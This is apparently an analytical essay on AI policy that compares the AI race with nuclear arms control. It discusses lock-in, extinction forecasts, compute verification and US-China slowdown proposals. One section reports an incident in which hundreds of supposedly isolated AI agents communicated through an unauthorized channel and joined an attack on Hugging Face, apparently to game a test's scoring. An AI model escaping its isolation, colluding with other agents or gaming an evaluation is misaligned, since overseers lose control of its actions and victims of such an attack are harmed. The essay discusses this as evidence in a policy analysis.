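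He said little about AI, but AI would strengthen his argument. In "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that an AI system could preserve a ruler's aims indefinitely, because it does not age and engineers can copy it without errors. AI could also do the work of informers and secret policemen. East Germany employed about 91,000 full-time state security staff to watch 16 million people, roughly one for every 180. Any of those staff might have lost faith in the regime.

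One objection is that a ruler could make his power permanent this way only if the AI obeyed him, while a loss of control requires that it obey nobody. Both are possible, but if there is only a 40 percent chance that anyone can control such a system, the chance of a permanent human dictatorship cannot be higher than 40 percent. The ruler would also depend on the few people able to change the AI's instructions, and they could plot against him. A Chinese lead in AI would still fall far short of a Chinese world government, because other countries would exist and some would have nuclear weapons. Caplan's 5 percent is a guess about a thousand years, so it is of little use in judging a policy for the next ten.

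Caplan also warned that people frightened of some other global disaster might accept a world government to prevent it. An international authority strong enough to stop all dangerous AI could become a tyranny, and so could an American government or company that won the AI race. His argument therefore supports keeping many independent centers of power more clearly than it supports an American victory.

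Even a small chance that domination would be permanent matters a great deal. Suppose extinction is 1,000 times as bad as temporary domination, and permanent domination is half as bad as extinction. If domination has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent, extinction is only about 20 times as bad as domination on average. Hook's objection to Russell is therefore stronger for AI than it was for the Soviet Union, whose rule over its satellites lasted about forty years.

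### The size of the worst case

Research on nuclear winter does not support the claim that a nuclear war would kill everyone. People make that claim about AI more often, and it is harder to rule out because, unlike the soot from a nuclear war, an AI that wanted to kill everyone could pursue survivors in distant countries. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament that asked the same people about both dangers. Their median estimates follow.

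| Cause of human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups in the tournament thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to end the species. Opinion outside the tournament is much more divided. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, while Tegmark puts the chance of losing control above 90 percent. At the other extreme, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that humans are still here three years after an open letter called for a pause, and says most pessimists have retreated to predicting mass unemployment. The first point is weak, because someone who put the risk at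 3 percent by 2100 would also have expected three years without a disaster.

Which policy is better can depend on which estimate is right. Suppose an American decision to race accounts for half of the extinction risk from AI, and extinction is 100 times as bad as domination. On the superforecasters' figure, racing is worth it if it lowers the chance of domination by more than 19 percentage points. On the specialists' figure, racing is not worth it even if it prevents domination that would otherwise be certain. If extinction is 1,000 times as bad, racing is not worth it on either figure. Russell's argument that extinction leaves no chance of recovery is therefore more relevant to AI than to nuclear war, as long as American restraint would lower the risk.

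### Physics, forecasts and incidents

By the 1950s physicists could calculate the blast from a bomb of a given size, and tests confirmed their figures well enough to plan a war. They made mistakes about fallout, fire and climate, but the biggest uncertainty about whether war would happen was how people would behave. With AI, the technology's behavior is uncertain too, because nobody can calculate from a system's design whether it will obey its developers. The evidence therefore consists mainly of forecasts and past failures.

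The most important incident so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

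Amodei, who took the attack as a warning, concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He adds that similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. A skeptic could argue that the agents were optimizing for a good score, not power, and that the company's safeguards were poor.

The attack is strong evidence that agents can work together against targets nobody gave them, but much weaker evidence about the chance of a global catastrophe. Suppose someone thought there was a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would be very hard to control, and that such an attack was four times as likely in that case as otherwise. The attack should raise their estimate to about 31 percent. Someone who thought the attack equally likely either way should not change their estimate.

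The nuclear near misses raised the same problem, but human hesitation had a different effect. In 1983 one officer's doubt stopped a false alarm from going further. In July 2026 about 500 agents on the message board did not join the attack, but the other 700 went ahead.

Developers can learn from small failures of AI before they build stronger systems, an opportunity that nuclear war did not offer. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about these dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and thinks developers can learn far more from current ones. This is a stronger argument for a slowdown that includes a research program than for one that only postpones the danger.

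### Counting missiles and counting chips

Satellites could photograph missile silos, and in 1972 the superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they destroyed 2,692 missiles and let inspectors watch a missile plant in each country for up to thirteen years. Anthropic cites this treaty as proof that verification is possible but says such arrangements took decades to build. It also thinks AI is harder to check, because a training run is easier to hide than a silo and the equipment has many ordinary uses, and that whoever cheats could take the lead.

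Some parts of AI are much easier to see than others. A one-gigawatt data center uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, so its buildings and power lines show up in satellite photographs. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could count the chips. Inspectors can't see from outside what the chips are doing, since the same ones can train a new model or serve customers. Better algorithms are the hardest to detect, because they may exist only as a file or in a researcher's head.

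Algorithmic progress limits how long a cap on computing power would work. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a lab could achieve the same performance with one-eighth of the computing power after two years. The cap would have to keep falling to prevent capabilities from increasing.

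Biological weapons may be a closer precedent for AI than missiles. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but had no inspections. It then ran a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people in laboratories that could pass as civilian. Supporters of racing can fairly cite this case, though it is better evidence against unverified agreements than against verified ones.

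*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a survey by Chinese and Western researchers, groups verification methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Examples might be inspectors with access to a company's records, mathematical proof of what a computation did, and monitoring equipment in data centers. According to the survey, the methods vary in maturity, and practical arrangements need more research and testing. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an overview by the blogger josefely (2026), separates methods that one country can use alone from those that need the other's cooperation. Governments can start watching data centers before the cooperative methods are in place.

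### Companies as decision-makers

Governments owned the nuclear weapons and decided when to build or test them, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems and compete with each other as well as with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Missile manufacturers could not have made such an offer. However, Anthropic admits that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in front.

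Companies also have their own reasons to favor certain rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed to slow down. These interests do not make the proposal wrong, but they are a good reason for someone else to set and enforce the limits.

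So far the American government has mostly left this to the companies. At the end of September 2026, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

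Companies are also not clearly separate from the state. Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, and says the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. According to Stan, the Chinese researcher Liu Shaoshan argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security. China therefore has some reason to treat an American executive's essay as more than a private opinion.

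Private control of AI makes an agreement with China harder, because more people have to comply, but it makes slowing down at home easier. Kennedy could not pass a law that bound Khrushchev, but Congress can bind every American AI company at once, so none would have to fear that its American competitors would carry on. In the AI race, the United States and China face the problem that the superpowers could solve only by treaty, but that problem is much smaller within each country.

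### What carries over

Hook's warning that a declared preference changes what a rival does applies to AI. China would have less reason to accept limits in return if the United States announced that it would stop developing AI regardless of what China did, and no reason to hold back if the United States announced that it would race regardless. A conditional statement avoids both problems. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Weeks earlier, Amodei had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He can hold both views if he thinks China is unlikely to agree, but a Chinese official could easily conclude that the offer was not serious.

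Worst-case views of a rival can also be wrong, as they were about the missile gap. In June 2026, Goldstein thought China was unlikely to join any AI arms control effort. Three months later, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments would create a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. They also agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). These small steps require neither side to give up computing power, so they don't refute Goldstein, but they are evidence against the belief that China will discuss nothing.

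Hopeful views of a rival can be as mistaken as fearful ones. American analysts underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the late 1960s, and the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons program for two decades after promising not to have one.

### A verified slowdown as a third option

The contributors to *Partisan Review* who rejected the choice between war and surrender often failed to estimate the risks of their alternative. The risks of the 2026 proposals for a slowdown by both the United States and China need scrutiny too, and the proposals differ greatly in what they would require.

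The most modest proposal is an alternative to a slowdown. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side fears losing its edge if it slows down alone. They propose cooperating only on dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks that spread through third countries, which would not require the two sides to trust each other or slow down. Neither side would give up much, but the proposal would not give anyone more time to make AI safe.

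Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the two countries negotiate a limit on how many gigawatts of new data centers each can build. The blog's author thinks even this coarse limit would cause a significant delay, because self-improving AI will need huge amounts of new capacity. The proposal's great advantage is that outsiders can see large data centers, but it would not stop algorithms from improving, and the side with more existing data centers would start ahead.

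Anthropic's proposal for a verified pause goes furthest. It would require labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic says the agreement must specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, but it has not answered those questions.

Any of the stronger proposals has to offer China something. Amodei wants to keep the controls on chip exports while he seeks an agreement, and Anthropic has argued that China is most likely to engage on safety if the American lead in computing power is secure. Salib and his co-author would instead have the United States threaten to throttle China's AI to win a deal that slows both sides. This threat is conditional, as Russell's was, but it is not a threat of war. If China agreed, the United States would have to relax the pressure and give up some of its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier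 Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for the United States to take reasonable precautions without a deal.

The other drawback of an agreement is that China might cheat. Suppose, as before, that a race brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and a 17 percent chance of domination, and that an agreement both sides keep lowers these to 3 percent and about 5 percent. If China cheats and nobody notices, the chances are 10 percent and 72 percent, the same as if the United States had stood aside. If the United States catches the cheating in time, it returns to the race slightly behind, and the chances are 15 percent and about 21 percent. The table gives the highest chance of Chinese cheating at which the agreement is still better than racing.

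| Chance of catching a cheat in time | If catastrophe is twice as bad as domination | If it is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 71% |
| 50% | 59% | 81% |
| 90% | 81% | 91% |

Imperfect verification can therefore be good enough. Someone who thinks catastrophe is five times as bad as domination should accept an agreement with a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating, unless he is more than 81 percent sure that China will cheat. Someone who thinks catastrophe is only twice as bad should care much more about inspections. The table probably understates the value of inspections, because a government that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. But the table also assumes that an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to 3 percent. If developers wasted the extra time and the risk fell only to 12 percent, someone who thought catastrophe twice as bad should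 reject an agreement that lacked inspections when the chance of cheating was above about 29 percent.

Neither government has yet offered such a deal. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety within a week of agreeing to the incident channel (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November he and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen reported that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). American voters might support going further. In an October poll that josefely cites, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slow. The pollsters did not ask how much risk of a Chinese lead people would accept in return for slower development.
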